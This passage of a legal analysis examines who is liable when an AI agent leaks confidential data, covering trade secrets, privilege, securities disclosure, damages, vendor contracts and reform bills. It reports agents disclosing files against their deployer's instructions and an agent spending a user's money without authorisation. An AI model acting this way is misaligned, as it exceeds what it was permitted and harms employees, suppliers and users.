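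A deployer is not liable for a leak merely because it was foreseeable. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside an English ground. Balls had left the ground about six times in thirty years, so the club could have foreseen the accident. The House of Lords still held that the club was not negligent, because the chance of an injury was so small. A deployer could argue the same way about an agent that leaks once in 10,000 messages, but the comparison weakens if the agent sends 20,000 messages a year and so leaks about twice a year.

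The retailer is unlikely to win on foreseeability, regardless of the experimental results. It had instructed its agent not to share staff files, which is good evidence that it had anticipated this kind of leak.

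## Trade secrets, access keys and other secrets outside breach laws

The folder that the retailer's agent sent to the recruitment agency also contained two working access keys and a supplier's price list. Breach-notification laws generally don't cover either, because nearly all of them protect personal data. If the folder had held only the keys and the price list, the retailer would probably not have been required by statute to notify anyone.

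### Login details and trade secrets in notification laws

Several other states, including New York, Florida and Illinois, have rules on usernames and passwords similar to California's. An access key usually belongs to a program and has no person's username attached, so these laws don't seem to cover it. California also requires notice when a stranger acquires encrypted personal information along with a key that could make it readable. The retailer's keys would count under that rule only if the agency also had the encrypted data.

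Under the GDPR, an access key matters less than the data it opens. If somebody at the agency used a key to read customer records, that would be a new breach, and the retailer might have to report it separately.

One EU rule does cover trade secrets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU)* (2024) applies to cloud providers, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and some other digital businesses. ENISA's *Implementing Regulation*, a summary by the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the exfiltration of trade secrets among seven kinds of incident that these companies must report. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. A retailer that only sells its own goods is probably outside the rule. A marketplace is covered, but it would probably not have to report the leak of a supplier's price list, since the rule concerns the marketplace's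 own trade secrets.

### The startup that revealed a rival's offer

Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, described such a leak in a post on X on 28 November 2025. A startup founder had emailed to ask whether Zoho would buy the company, naming another interested buyer and the price it had offered. According to The Week's *"It was my fault" AI agent leaks biz secrets to Zoho's Vembu*, the startup's "browser AI agent" then sent a second email, apologising for disclosing "confidential information about other discussions" and saying that it was at fault.

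Vembu's post is the only source for the story. NDTV (2025) notes that he did not identify the startup or the agent, or say whether he had replied. Some readers suspected that a person had leaked the offer on purpose and then blamed software. That is possible, since a seller gains when one bidder learns what another will pay.

If the account is accurate, breach-notification law would not have required the startup to warn the other bidder, because a company's offer is not personal data. The bidder would have had to rely on trade secret law or on a confidentiality agreement.

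### Does broad access forfeit a trade secret?

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, protects business information if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. *Directive (EU) 2016/943* has a similar definition and requires the person lawfully in control of the information to take "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. UK regulations use the same wording. A price list or a bid for a company can qualify under any of these laws.

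An agent with broad access puts secrecy at risk just by opening files, because their contents normally go to the developer's servers. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc* (2026), a woman representing herself claimed that OpenAI had taken frameworks she had developed in ChatGPT. The federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed her trade secret claim because she had shared the material with OpenAI, which had no duty to keep it confidential, and so had not taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls this the first decision to confront the issue directly. The National Law Review sees the same danger in *United States v. Heppner*, a case about legal privilege, where the court held that users of public AI platforms "do not have substantial privacy interests" in what they type.

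Both cases involved public tools. A business that buys access to a model under a contract can require the developer to keep its data confidential, as it would with a payroll company. If it does, *Trinidad* should not apply. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, Gershenson and Pope (2026) expect courts to examine both the contracts and the technical safeguards.

No court seems to have decided whether an owner loses trade secret protection because of broad permissions alone. The owner can argue that the law has never required perfect security. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*, a US appeals court accepted that confidentiality agreements in employment contracts may be enough by themselves, at least at the start of a case. But another appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, requires more than "normal business precautions", and a default setting that nobody reviewed hardly meets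 that standard.

The better view is that broad access should count against the owner without deciding the case. An owner who restricts staff access, marks documents and binds the developer by contract has taken substantial steps to protect the secret, even if the agent can open a folder it shouldn't. The owner's argument becomes much weaker after a first leak. Trade secret law requires continuing measures, and an owner who leaves the same folder open to the same agent has ignored a specific warning.

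Under US law, the supplier's precautions to protect the price list matter first, because the supplier owns the secret. If the supplier made the retailer promise confidentiality, the retailer's careless settings should not destroy the supplier's rights. The EU wording is less clear because the retailer might also count as a person lawfully in control of the list, but penalising the supplier for its customer's mistake would be odd.

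### Does one mistaken email end secrecy?

Judge Federico's Tenth Circuit opinion in *Snyder v. Beam Technologies, Inc* (2025) concerns a human error much like one an AI agent could make. John Snyder had a list of more than 40,000 insurance brokers from a previous employer. He meant to send his new colleagues at Beam only the brokers for three states, but each spreadsheet also contained the full list in a separate tab. Ten people received the full list, and Snyder later sued Beam for misusing it.

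The court said that disclosing a trade secret does not automatically end its protection, but that the holder must then act to limit the damage. Snyder had not marked the list as confidential, asked for it back or told the recipients of his mistake, and he had told Beam's chief executive that he had shared it on purpose. The court rejected his trade secret claims. One judge dissented on this point and would have sent the question of secrecy back to the trial court.

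A New York court was more forgiving when the claimant, HMS, accidentally filed confidential documents on a public court website, according to JD Supra's *When E-Filing Goes Wrong*. Two former vice presidents downloaded them the same day and said they were curious about the company. The court held that the filing had not destroyed HMS's trade secrets. It relied partly on the two men's existing duty of confidentiality, so the ruling would help less if a stranger had found the documents.

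Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret can survive accidental disclosure. The Act forbids a person to use or disclose a trade secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was one and that it had reached them "by accident or mistake". This applies only if they knew or had reason to know this before materially changing their position, for example by signing a contract in reliance on the information. Promptly notifying the recipient therefore matters legally, because they can't claim ignorance from then on.

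This makes an agent's apology useful. Once Vembu had read it, he had reason to know that the other buyer's offer was confidential and had been disclosed by mistake. The retailer's agent may have protected the price list in the same way, although the agency would not learn from a vague apology for "extra attachments" that one of them was a trade secret.

Merely receiving a secret by mistake is not misappropriation. When the translation company TransPerfect was for sale under a Delaware court order, a court-appointed custodian put documents for bidders in an online data room, and some mistakenly showed unredacted customer information. The custodian replaced those files a few weeks later, but a bidder that owned TransPerfect's main rival, Lionbridge, had already downloaded them. The trial judge, Denise Cote, held in 2022 that the custodian's error did not mean the bidder had used "improper means".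 The law firm Steptoe reports that she found it "noteworthy" that TransPerfect had never asked for the documents back.

In *TransPerfect Global v. Lionbridge Technologies* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld the result in a ruling that does not bind later courts. The defendants did not dispute that the customer prices were still trade secrets, but TransPerfect lost because it could not show that any use of them by Lionbridge had caused it a loss. An owner who acts quickly may therefore keep the secret and still have no successful claim against the recipient.

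### Privileged documents

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of court, and disclosing them to outsiders can waive it. Suppose an agent that assembles documents for a federal lawsuit gives the other side a memo from the company's lawyer. Under Rule 502(b), in U.S. Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), the company keeps the privilege if it meets three conditions:

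- the disclosure was inadvertent
- the company took reasonable steps to prevent it
- the company promptly took reasonable steps to rectify it

Under the official note to Rule 502, a party that screens documents with advanced software may have taken reasonable steps. A deployer could cite this, but the note is about software that looks for privileged documents, and an agent that both selects and sends documents poses a different risk. The party need not recheck everything it has handed over, but the note requires it to follow up "any obvious indications" of a mistake. An apology from the agent is surely one, and a company that left it unread for nine days would struggle to show that it responded promptly. It is safer to ask the judge beforehand for an order under Rule 502(d), which can preserve the privilege no matter how careless the disclosure was.

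Rule 502(b) covers only disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency, so other law would have governed the email to the recruitment agency if the retailer's folder had contained its lawyer's advice. According to the note, most US courts find a waiver only if the holder was careless and did not ask for the document back in time. *Terry v. Register Tapes*, as summarized by Midpage, involved a privileged email sent by mistake before any lawsuit. The court applied California law and found no waiver.

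The recipient may also have a duty. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who receives a document and has reason to know that someone sent it by mistake must promptly tell the sender.

### Information about a listed company

Regulation FD, an SEC rule, stops listed companies from giving important information to favoured investors first. Under eCFR's *§ 243.100 General rule regarding selective disclosure*, a company that discloses material nonpublic information about itself to certain recipients must also disclose it to the public. These recipients include brokers, investment advisers, funds, and shareholders who could foreseeably trade on the information. Material information is information a reasonable investor would consider important, such as unpublished earnings or a planned merger.

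If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must publish the information "promptly". eCFR's *§ 243.101 Definitions* sets the limit at 24 hours or the start of the next trading day on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. The time limit starts when a senior official learns of the disclosure and knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and nonpublic. An AI agent is not a senior official, so the time limit would not start just because the agent acknowledged the disclosure.

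If a listed company's agent answers a shareholder's routine question and attaches the draft quarterly results, the company might argue that Regulation FD covers only disclosures by the company or a "person acting on behalf of" it, and that software is not a person. If the agent is treated as a tool, however, the company itself sent the email. The company would normally comply by filing a Form 8-K, which discloses the secret to the whole market, whereas trade secret law rewards the company for getting the information back.

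A company can avoid publication if the recipient owes it a duty of confidence, as its lawyers do, or expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2000, it explained that the agreement can come after the disclosure, provided the recipient has not yet passed the information on or traded on it. A company that notices the email within the hour can therefore phone the shareholder and ask for that agreement. The retailer's folder does not raise this problem, because the rule covers recruitment agencies only if they own the company's shares.

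### Confidentiality agreements

Most business secrets that an agent receives from outside are covered by a contract, and in common-law countries a party that breaches it is normally liable however careful it was. But some agreements require only reasonable care, or the care the recipient takes with its own secrets, and under those the owner would have to show that the safeguards fell short.

Many agreements also require the recipient to notify the owner promptly of any unauthorised disclosure and help retrieve the information. This clause serves a similar purpose to breach-notification law for personal data, but only the owner can enforce it, and the parties set the deadline. If the startup in Vembu's account had signed such an agreement with the rival bidder, it had to notify that bidder of the disclosure.

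Unless a contract requires notice, US and European law seem to impose no general duty to tell a business that its secret has leaked. A court may still hold a party that stays silent responsible for losses that an early warning would have prevented, because an owner who does not know about the leak cannot contact the recipient.

The owner might also sue the deployer under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Misappropriation includes disclosing a secret without consent when the discloser knew, or had reason to know, that it had acquired the secret under a duty of confidentiality. Read literally, this definition does not require an intention to disclose, so an agent's mistaken email could qualify. *Snyder* and *TransPerfect* do not settle the question, because both were claims against recipients.

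### Access keys

A leaked access key keeps working until somebody revokes it, regardless of who has been notified, and attackers can use it immediately. In 2023, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that attackers were using cloud-service keys within five minutes of their appearance in public code. A key sent in a private email to a recruitment agency is much less exposed, but a promise to delete the email is a poor substitute for a new key, since anyone who opened the file could have copied the old one in seconds.

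The retailer should first find out which service issued each key. If a key belongs to the retailer's own account, an administrator can normally revoke it at once without the agency's cooperation. If it opens a supplier's or customer's system, only that company may be able to revoke it, and the retailer has to call them. The model's developer can't revoke a key it didn't issue. Revoking a key stops every program that depends on it, so companies usually create a replacement, switch the programs over and then cancel the old key. If the key opens customer records, it is probably better to revoke it immediately, even if the programs are down for an hour.

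After that, the retailer needs the access logs for all nine days. If they show that a stranger used the key to reach personal data, the notification laws apply after all. If there are no logs, the retailer cannot rule out such access, and a European regulator may well expect a report.

### What the retailer owes its supplier

The retailer probably owes its supplier no notice under any statute. What it owes depends on how it came to have the price list.

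If the retailer signed a confidentiality agreement, it has broken that agreement, unless the agreement promised only reasonable care. Even then, the retailer would have to explain why an invoicing agent could open the list. The retailer must follow any notice clause exactly, and if the deadline ran from the disclosure itself, it has already missed it. If there was no agreement but the list was marked confidential, the retailer may still have had a duty to keep it secret, though the supplier's case would be weaker. If the supplier sends the same list to anyone who asks, the list is not a secret and the retailer owes nothing.

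In the first two cases the retailer should tell the supplier on the day it discovers the email, whether or not a clause requires it. It should say who received the list and when, and forward the agent's apology. It should also write to the agency, identify the price list as confidential, and ask for written confirmation that nobody has kept or passed on a copy. The supplier can then send its own demand. A recruitment agency has little use for wholesale prices, so a prompt request will probably preserve the secret, unless the agency has another client that competes with the supplier and has already seen the prices.

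## What injured parties can recover, and how contracts shift the loss

To recover money from the retailer, the staff and the supplier it notified would have to prove a loss that the law recognises. Many people whose data has leaked can't do that because nobody has misused it yet, so a court could find that the retailer was careless and still award nothing. If the court does award something, the retailer will try to recover part of it from the companies that supplied its agent, and the contracts may then matter more than who was at fault.

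### Standing in US federal courts

A claimant in a US federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Supreme Court let only those people recover damages for the false flag. The other 6,332 had the same flag in their files, but the Court held that the risk of a future disclosure did not entitle them to damages.

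The retailer's staff have a stronger case than the 6,332, since their records did leave the company. But the Court compared the false reports to defamation, and noted in a footnote that defamation cases generally require evidence that a document was "actually read and not merely processed". The retailer would rely on that footnote if nobody at the agency had opened the folder. If the agency's AI agent had opened it, a court would have to decide whether software can read a document in this sense.

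*McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021) is closer to an agent's mistake. An employee accidentally emailed all of the company's roughly 65 employees a spreadsheet with the social security numbers of about 130 current and former workers. The Second Circuit held that the workers had no standing because nobody had targeted their data and there was no sign of misuse. Two years later, in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan*, the same court let a former employee sue after a hacker had obtained her social security number. Victims of an accident may therefore find it harder to get into federal court than victims of a theft, even if the same data is exposed.

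Recovery also depends on the type of data disclosed. Bloomberg Law's *SeatGeek Dodges Proposed Class Action Over TikTok, Meta Trackers* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed a claim about IP addresses and device models because nobody reasonably expects those to be private. Social security numbers are much more sensitive.

### Purely financial loss

A claimant with standing still needs a loss that negligence law compensates. Claimants suing the software vendor ConnectWise in the US District Court for the District of Arizona listed invasion of privacy, the reduced value of their data and the time spent protecting themselves. None of these is a physical injury or damage to property, so defendants invoke the economic loss rule, which defeated the businesses' claims over the Southern California gas leak.

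California makes an exception to this rule if the parties have a "special relationship", which depends partly on whether the defendant's service was meant to affect the claimant and whether the harm was foreseeable. In *In re Yahoo! Inc. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (Midpage), the court found that Yahoo's users had adequately alleged such a relationship, so the rule did not bar their claim.

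A vendor may owe a similar duty to people it has never dealt with. Covington's *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024) describes a suit against Accellion, whose file-transfer product allegedly had security flaws that exposed consumers' data. The judge let the negligence claim proceed, but considered only what the plaintiffs had alleged. The retailer's staff could make the same argument against a connector's vendor.

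Other states treat the rule differently. In *Dittman*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that it does not bar a claim if the duty exists independently of any contract. But in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), a federal appeals court applying Illinois and Missouri law rejected negligence claims by banks that had reissued customers' cards after hackers broke into a supermarket chain. Like the banks, the supplier of the price list is a business that could have negotiated protection in advance, so it would do better to sue for breach of contract.

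### California's fixed sums

Section 1798.150 of California's Civil Code lets claimants recover a fixed sum without proving what they lost. According to FindLaw, it covers "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure" that results from a business's failure to maintain reasonable security. The word "disclosure" helps victims of accidental leaks, but a deployer could still argue that the section also requires unauthorised access, which would exclude an attachment nobody opened. In *Stasi v. Inmediata* (2020), a federal judge let a claim proceed against a health-billing company that had accidentally made patients' records searchable online, although no hacker was involved.

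The statute itself gives a range of $100 to $750 per person per incident, but the state adjusts it for inflation. Cole and Ocampo (2025), in *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025*, give the current range as $107 to $799. Counsel Stack shows that the next adjustment is due in January 2027. For the retailer's 800 Californian staff, the total would therefore be:

- at the minimum, 800 × $107 = $85,600
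- at the maximum, 800 × $799 = $639,200

A staff member who lost more than the fixed sum could claim the actual loss instead. The court chooses a sum within the range, considering factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets.

The staff must first meet several conditions:

- The retailer must be a "business" under the California Consumer Privacy Act, for example because its annual revenue exceeds $26,625,000.
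- The data must be unencrypted, unredacted and of a listed kind, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.150* shows. A name with a social security number qualifies.
- The disclosure must have resulted from the retailer's failure to maintain reasonable security.
- The staff must give the retailer 30 days' written notice before suing for the fixed sums, and they lose the right to those sums if it cures the violation in that time.

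The parties would argue mostly about security. The retailer could hardly cure the violation, because under the section, improving security after a breach does not cure that breach. The sums are also too small for the usual way defendants move class actions to federal court, which generally requires more than $5 million at stake. The case would probably stay in a California court, where *TransUnion* does not apply.

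### Compensation for distress in the EU

Article 82 of the GDPR sets no fixed sums for compensation. According to the law firm CMS, a claimant must prove material or non-material damage as well as an infringement. The damage does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness.

*IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice in case C-655/23, concerns a bank employee who used a career network to reply to a job applicant but sent the message to the wrong person. According to heise's *Job application data breach*, the message rejected the applicant's salary demand and made a new offer, and the recipient, a former colleague of his, forwarded it to him. Reed Smith's *ECJ tightens rules on GDPR injunctions and damages* reports that a regional court in Darmstadt upheld his claim for damages, but a higher court in Frankfurt dismissed it.

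The Court of Justice held that worry and annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves the feelings and their negative consequences. Neither the seriousness of the controller's fault nor an injunction against repeating the infringement affects the amount of compensation (A&O Shearman, *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR*, 2025). A deployer liable for its agent's email therefore pays the same whether it was slightly or very careless.

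The case is harder when nobody has opened the attachment. In *MediaMarktSaturn*, the court held that fear of future misuse is not damage if it is established that the recipient never learned what the papers said. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 20 June 2024* (2024) concerned a tax adviser that had posted a client's tax return to an old address, and it was uncertain what the new occupants had seen. A well-proven fear of disclosure can be enough in that situation. The retailer therefore has a financial reason to get evidence from the recruitment agency. The 400 German staff may have no claim for distress if the agency's logs prove that nobody opened the folder, but they may have one if this remains unknown.

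The sums are usually small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in November 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for a Facebook user who had lost control of a phone number and other profile data. At that rate the German staff would receive €40,000 in total, although a court might award more for bank details.

Under Article 82(4), each controller or processor responsible for the same damage is liable for all of it, so the staff can collect the full amount from whichever company is easiest to sue. Article 82(5) then lets the company that paid recover the others' shares. If the connector's vendor were 40% responsible, the retailer could pay the €40,000 and claim €16,000 back. These rules don't cover a developer or vendor that is neither a controller nor a processor.

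### *Farley v Paymaster* in the UK

UK law on compensation for distress may change soon. Paymaster, which trades as Equiniti, ran the pension scheme for Sussex Police. In 2019 it posted the annual statements of about 750 officers to old addresses, one of them 18 years out of date, according to Bates Wells' *Data breach claims boosted*. Each statement included a date of birth, national insurance number and salary details. The police had given Paymaster the correct addresses.

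More than 400 officers sued Paymaster, mostly because they feared someone would misuse their data. The High Court struck out all but 14 claims, because only those officers had an arguable case that someone had opened and read their statements. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Farley and others v Paymaster trading as Equiniti* (2025). Law360's *Court of Appeal (England and Wales) revives GDPR claims* (2025) reports that the officers did not have to prove a third party had seen the data or that their distress was serious, but their fear had to be well founded.

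Paymaster appealed on compensation, and the UK Supreme Court is considering in *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited* whether claims under the GDPR must pass a threshold of seriousness. The court heard the case on 7 and 8 October 2026 but had not published a judgment by early December. If it sets a threshold, many people whose details an AI agent sends to the wrong mailbox will recover nothing in the UK, even if the deployer admits the infringement.

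### Suing the customer and the vendor together

Claimants often sue every company involved because they can't see which one was at fault. In November 2025, hackers broke into Mixpanel, a data-analytics company that OpenAI used. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025), Jon Woodard sued both companies on 1 December for failing to protect users' names, email addresses and other details. In *Baton v. Ledger SAS* (Midpage), customers of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger sued it together with its e-commerce provider, Shopify, and TaskUs, which supplied support staff to Shopify.

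Alston & Bird explains that OpenAI first responded to Woodard's suit by asking the court to send the users to individual arbitration under its terms of use. Mixpanel first argued that the users had no standing and were OpenAI's customers, not its own. The claimants withdrew before answering either motion, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) notes that they can sue again. Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Mixpanel* reports that, in a separate suit by a company called Zebraline, a judge rejected several claims but let the company refile its negligence claim.

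Defendants could respond in the same ways after an accidental disclosure. Many US employers require staff to accept individual arbitration. If the retailer's 800 Californian staff had done so, each would have to bring a separate claim for at most $799, unless they could prove a larger loss. The developer and the tool vendor could say that they had no relationship with the staff.

### What the suppliers' terms provide

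If the staff win, the retailer can try to pass on the cost. An expert quoted by Independent Tribune compared this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product, and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer. But the retailer has a contract with its developer, and small customers usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the services agreement that OpenAI issued in May 2025. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the OpenAI agreement, still showed the 12-month cap in August 2026.

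| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Most the supplier will pay | The last 12 months' fees, even if it was negligent | The last 12 months' fees, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
| Indirect loss, such as lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, except after gross negligence, wilful misconduct, or a breach of its security or confidentiality duties |
| Outsiders' claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
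| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Claims related to its inputs and data, or to prohibited uses | Claims related to its content and applications, or to uses that break the agreement |

Customers have less protection when they use experimental features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for these features to $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI accepts no liability for its own.

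The terms also assign responsibility for what an agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for actions that OpenAI's agents take and content they share on the customers' behalf. Customers must also set limits and review the agents' communications. Anthropic's commercial customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts. xAI makes its customers responsible for actions by the customer or its permitted users, which seems to leave room to dispute who is responsible when an agent acts unprompted.

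OpenAI's clause on connected apps could also weaken a GDPR claim. Under the clause, a customer that enables an app authorises and instructs OpenAI to send the app relevant data. If a claimant argued that OpenAI, as a processor, had departed from the customer's instructions, OpenAI could cite the clause as evidence that it had followed them. The clause would help OpenAI less if the app received data unrelated to the task.

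### How a cap leaves the deployer with the loss

Suppose the retailer pays the developer $1,500 a month, and the leak costs the retailer $400,000 in compensation, notices, lawyers and investigation. An arbitrator finds the developer 40% responsible. Without a cap, the developer would owe $160,000 and the retailer would bear $240,000. With a cap of 12 months' fees, the developer owes $18,000 and the retailer bears $382,000, more than 95% of the loss. The retailer would bear the same amount even if the arbitrator had found the developer entirely responsible.

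The retailer might not recover even the $18,000 if its costs counted as indirect loss. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), a customer claimed the lost value of its mailing list after hackers broke into an email-marketing company. A federal appeals court held that the contract's exclusion of consequential loss barred the claim. Suing in negligence is unlikely to help either, because Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence, and the California Supreme Court held in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022) that the economic loss rule bars negligence claims that depend on the parties' contract.

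The cap does not bind the staff, who never agreed to it, so they could sue the developer for their full loss. The developer might then seek reimbursement from the retailer. Anthropic's customers must cover outsiders' claims related to data the customers provided, and the cap does not apply to this obligation. A claim about leaked staff records arguably qualifies. The retailer would respond that the clause excludes claims arising from Anthropic's own "violations of law", and the parties could disagree about whether that includes negligence. OpenAI's customers must cover claims related to applications they built, which would include the retailer's agent.

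Courts set limits on such clauses. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, but it left parties free to cap their liability for ordinary breaches of contract. A developer that only failed to train its model well enough would normally keep its cap. It is unclear how far a cap can reduce a claim under Article 82(5) between companies that share responsibility. Both developers' terms send most disputes to private arbitration, so few rulings on these questions are likely to become public.

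Larger customers can negotiate, and they often ask for a higher liability cap for data breaches, perhaps several times the annual fees. The definition of a breach then matters, because a clause that covers only unauthorised access to the supplier's systems would not cover an email that the customer's own agent sent.

### Insurance

A deployer's ordinary liability insurance often will not cover a leak, whether or not AI is involved. Since 2014, Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered an exclusion for claims arising from access to or disclosure of confidential or personal information, including trade secrets and customer lists. In January 2026, ISO added optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes some invasions of privacy. Form CG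 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. The exclusion extends to any actual or alleged use of AI by any person, so it could apply even if an employee had approved the agent's email.

Cyber insurance is a better fit, since it usually covers investigation, notices, legal defence and compensation after a data breach. A deployer should check whether its policy covers accidental disclosure by software, or only intrusions and mistakes by employees. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a specialist policy that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. It might not pay if an agent leaks no more often than its tests predicted. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links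 its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes controls on the data an agent collects and on leaks of personal data and trade secrets.

An insurer that has paid the retailer can normally sue the developer in the retailer's place. But it gets only the retailer's rights, so the 12-month cap applies to the insurer too.

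## Proposals to change the law

Most of the rules that would decide the retailer's case predate companies' use of AI agents, and some of the results look odd. For example, the developer can limit its liability to a year's fees, and no statute requires the retailer to tell its supplier about the leaked price list. Proposals differ on which results to change, and some would leave the statutes alone.

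### Guidance instead of new law

Existing law has been applied to new software before, as when a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that state tort law and the FTC's powers could both be used to hold AI companies accountable. He called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in also relied on existing law, telling the company, according to Dempsey, that it may have violated consumer protection and data-privacy statutes. Forkast reports that the FTC said in a March 2026 policy statement that existing law covers AI agents.

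One view is that regulators only need to explain how the rules apply. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a bill that takes a similar approach, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to publish standards and best practices for securing agents.

But the common law adapts through judgments, and accidental leaks produce few of them because the sums are small, many of the claims go to arbitration, and companies settle. Guidance also can't remove a liability cap or create a claim for a loss that the law doesn't recognise. Ohm himself urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

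Defenders of current law can respond that a statute about a fast-moving technology soon becomes outdated. Their best example is the EU's AI Act, which was drafted before agents were in wide use and, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, fits them poorly. Reason (2025) adds that pending court cases may settle whether AI companies owe a duty of care. Relying on the courts seems reasonable for negligence but not for notification, because a court can't add trade secrets to a statutory list of personal data.

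Guidance alone would not change whom the retailer pays or how much. It would help the retailer learn sooner whether an unopened attachment counts as "acquired" in California, and whether its agent's apology started the 72-hour notification period in Germany.

### Strict liability for deployers

A statute could make deployers liable for their agents' harmful disclosures however careful they had been, which would end the argument about whether software can commit a tort. Mihailis Diamantis proposes a similar rule in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). A company would answer for an algorithm as it would for an employee if it had substantial control over the algorithm and benefited substantially from it. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, including businesses that use it. Their liability would have been capped at €2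 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious immaterial harm that led to financial loss. Operators of other AI would have been liable unless they proved they were not at fault. The Commission did not take up the plan.

The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives the classic argument for strict liability, which is that negligence law encourages people to take care but not to do less of something that stays risky even when they are careful. Suppose the deployer whose agent sends 20,000 messages a year checks attachments and closes unnecessary folders, but the agent still causes $36,000 of loss a year. Suppose also that the agent saves $25,000 a year compared with a clerk who never leaks. Under negligence law, a careful deployer will keep the agent because the victims bear the $36,000. Under strict liability, the deployer would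 have to pay that amount, so it would go back to the clerk, and everyone together would be $11,000 a year better off.

The objection to strict liability for deployers is that many could not manage the risk. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call it an open legal question and warn that, without insurance or other ways to manage the exposure, it would become an obstacle to using agents at all. Supporters would say that deployers can still limit the agent's access, change supplier or pass the cost on to the supplier. Passing on the cost is doubtful while suppliers cap their liability at a year's fees, so a strict liability statute would probably also need a rule on supplier contracts.

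The 800 Californian staff would no longer have to show that leaving every folder open was careless, though they would still have to prove a loss. The change would be smaller for the 400 German staff, because the retailer already has to prove that its safeguards were appropriate. The rule would matter most to a more careful retailer, which would probably win under current law.

### Liability for developers

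Some people support Ohm's recommendation of strict liability for developers because they worry about who can fix the product. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, cites OpenAI's experimental agent Operator, which reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation after a safeguard failed. The user could not repair that safeguard.

The most developed American bill is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. Under the text of U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), AI systems are products and a developer is liable for harm from careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty. It is also strictly liable for a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Three features would help the victims of a leak:

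- Harm includes "financial or reputational injury", which removes the main obstacle to product liability claims over leaked data.
- A product's design includes unexpected behaviours that appear in it, so a developer could hardly argue that a model's habit of attaching too much was nobody's design.
- A court may infer a defect from an incident of a kind that ordinarily results from one, without proof of the specific fault.

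Under the bill, a deployer would be liable only if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it, or if the developer cannot be made to pay. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case once a solvent developer is a party. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary argues that this kind of accountability gives AI companies a reason to put safety ahead of a quick release.

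The bill goes too far in shielding deployers from liability for accidental disclosures. Leaving every folder open to an agent is careless, but it is neither a modification nor an intentional misuse, so the federal claim would give a deployer no reason to restrict access. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, so staff could arguably still sue the deployer for negligence in state court, but the deployer would surely argue that such a suit conflicts with its right to dismissal. A clause making deployers liable for the access they grant would remove this doubt.

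The National Law Review also objects that the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier, which may violate due process.

The retailer's liability under the bill would depend on who built its agent. If it bought a finished agent and used it as intended, it would drop out of the federal case and the developer would face the staff's claims alone. If it wrote the agent's software itself, it would probably be a developer too, because the definition covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. Either way, the supplier could not sue under the bill over its price list, because the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, even though the findings mention harm to businesses.

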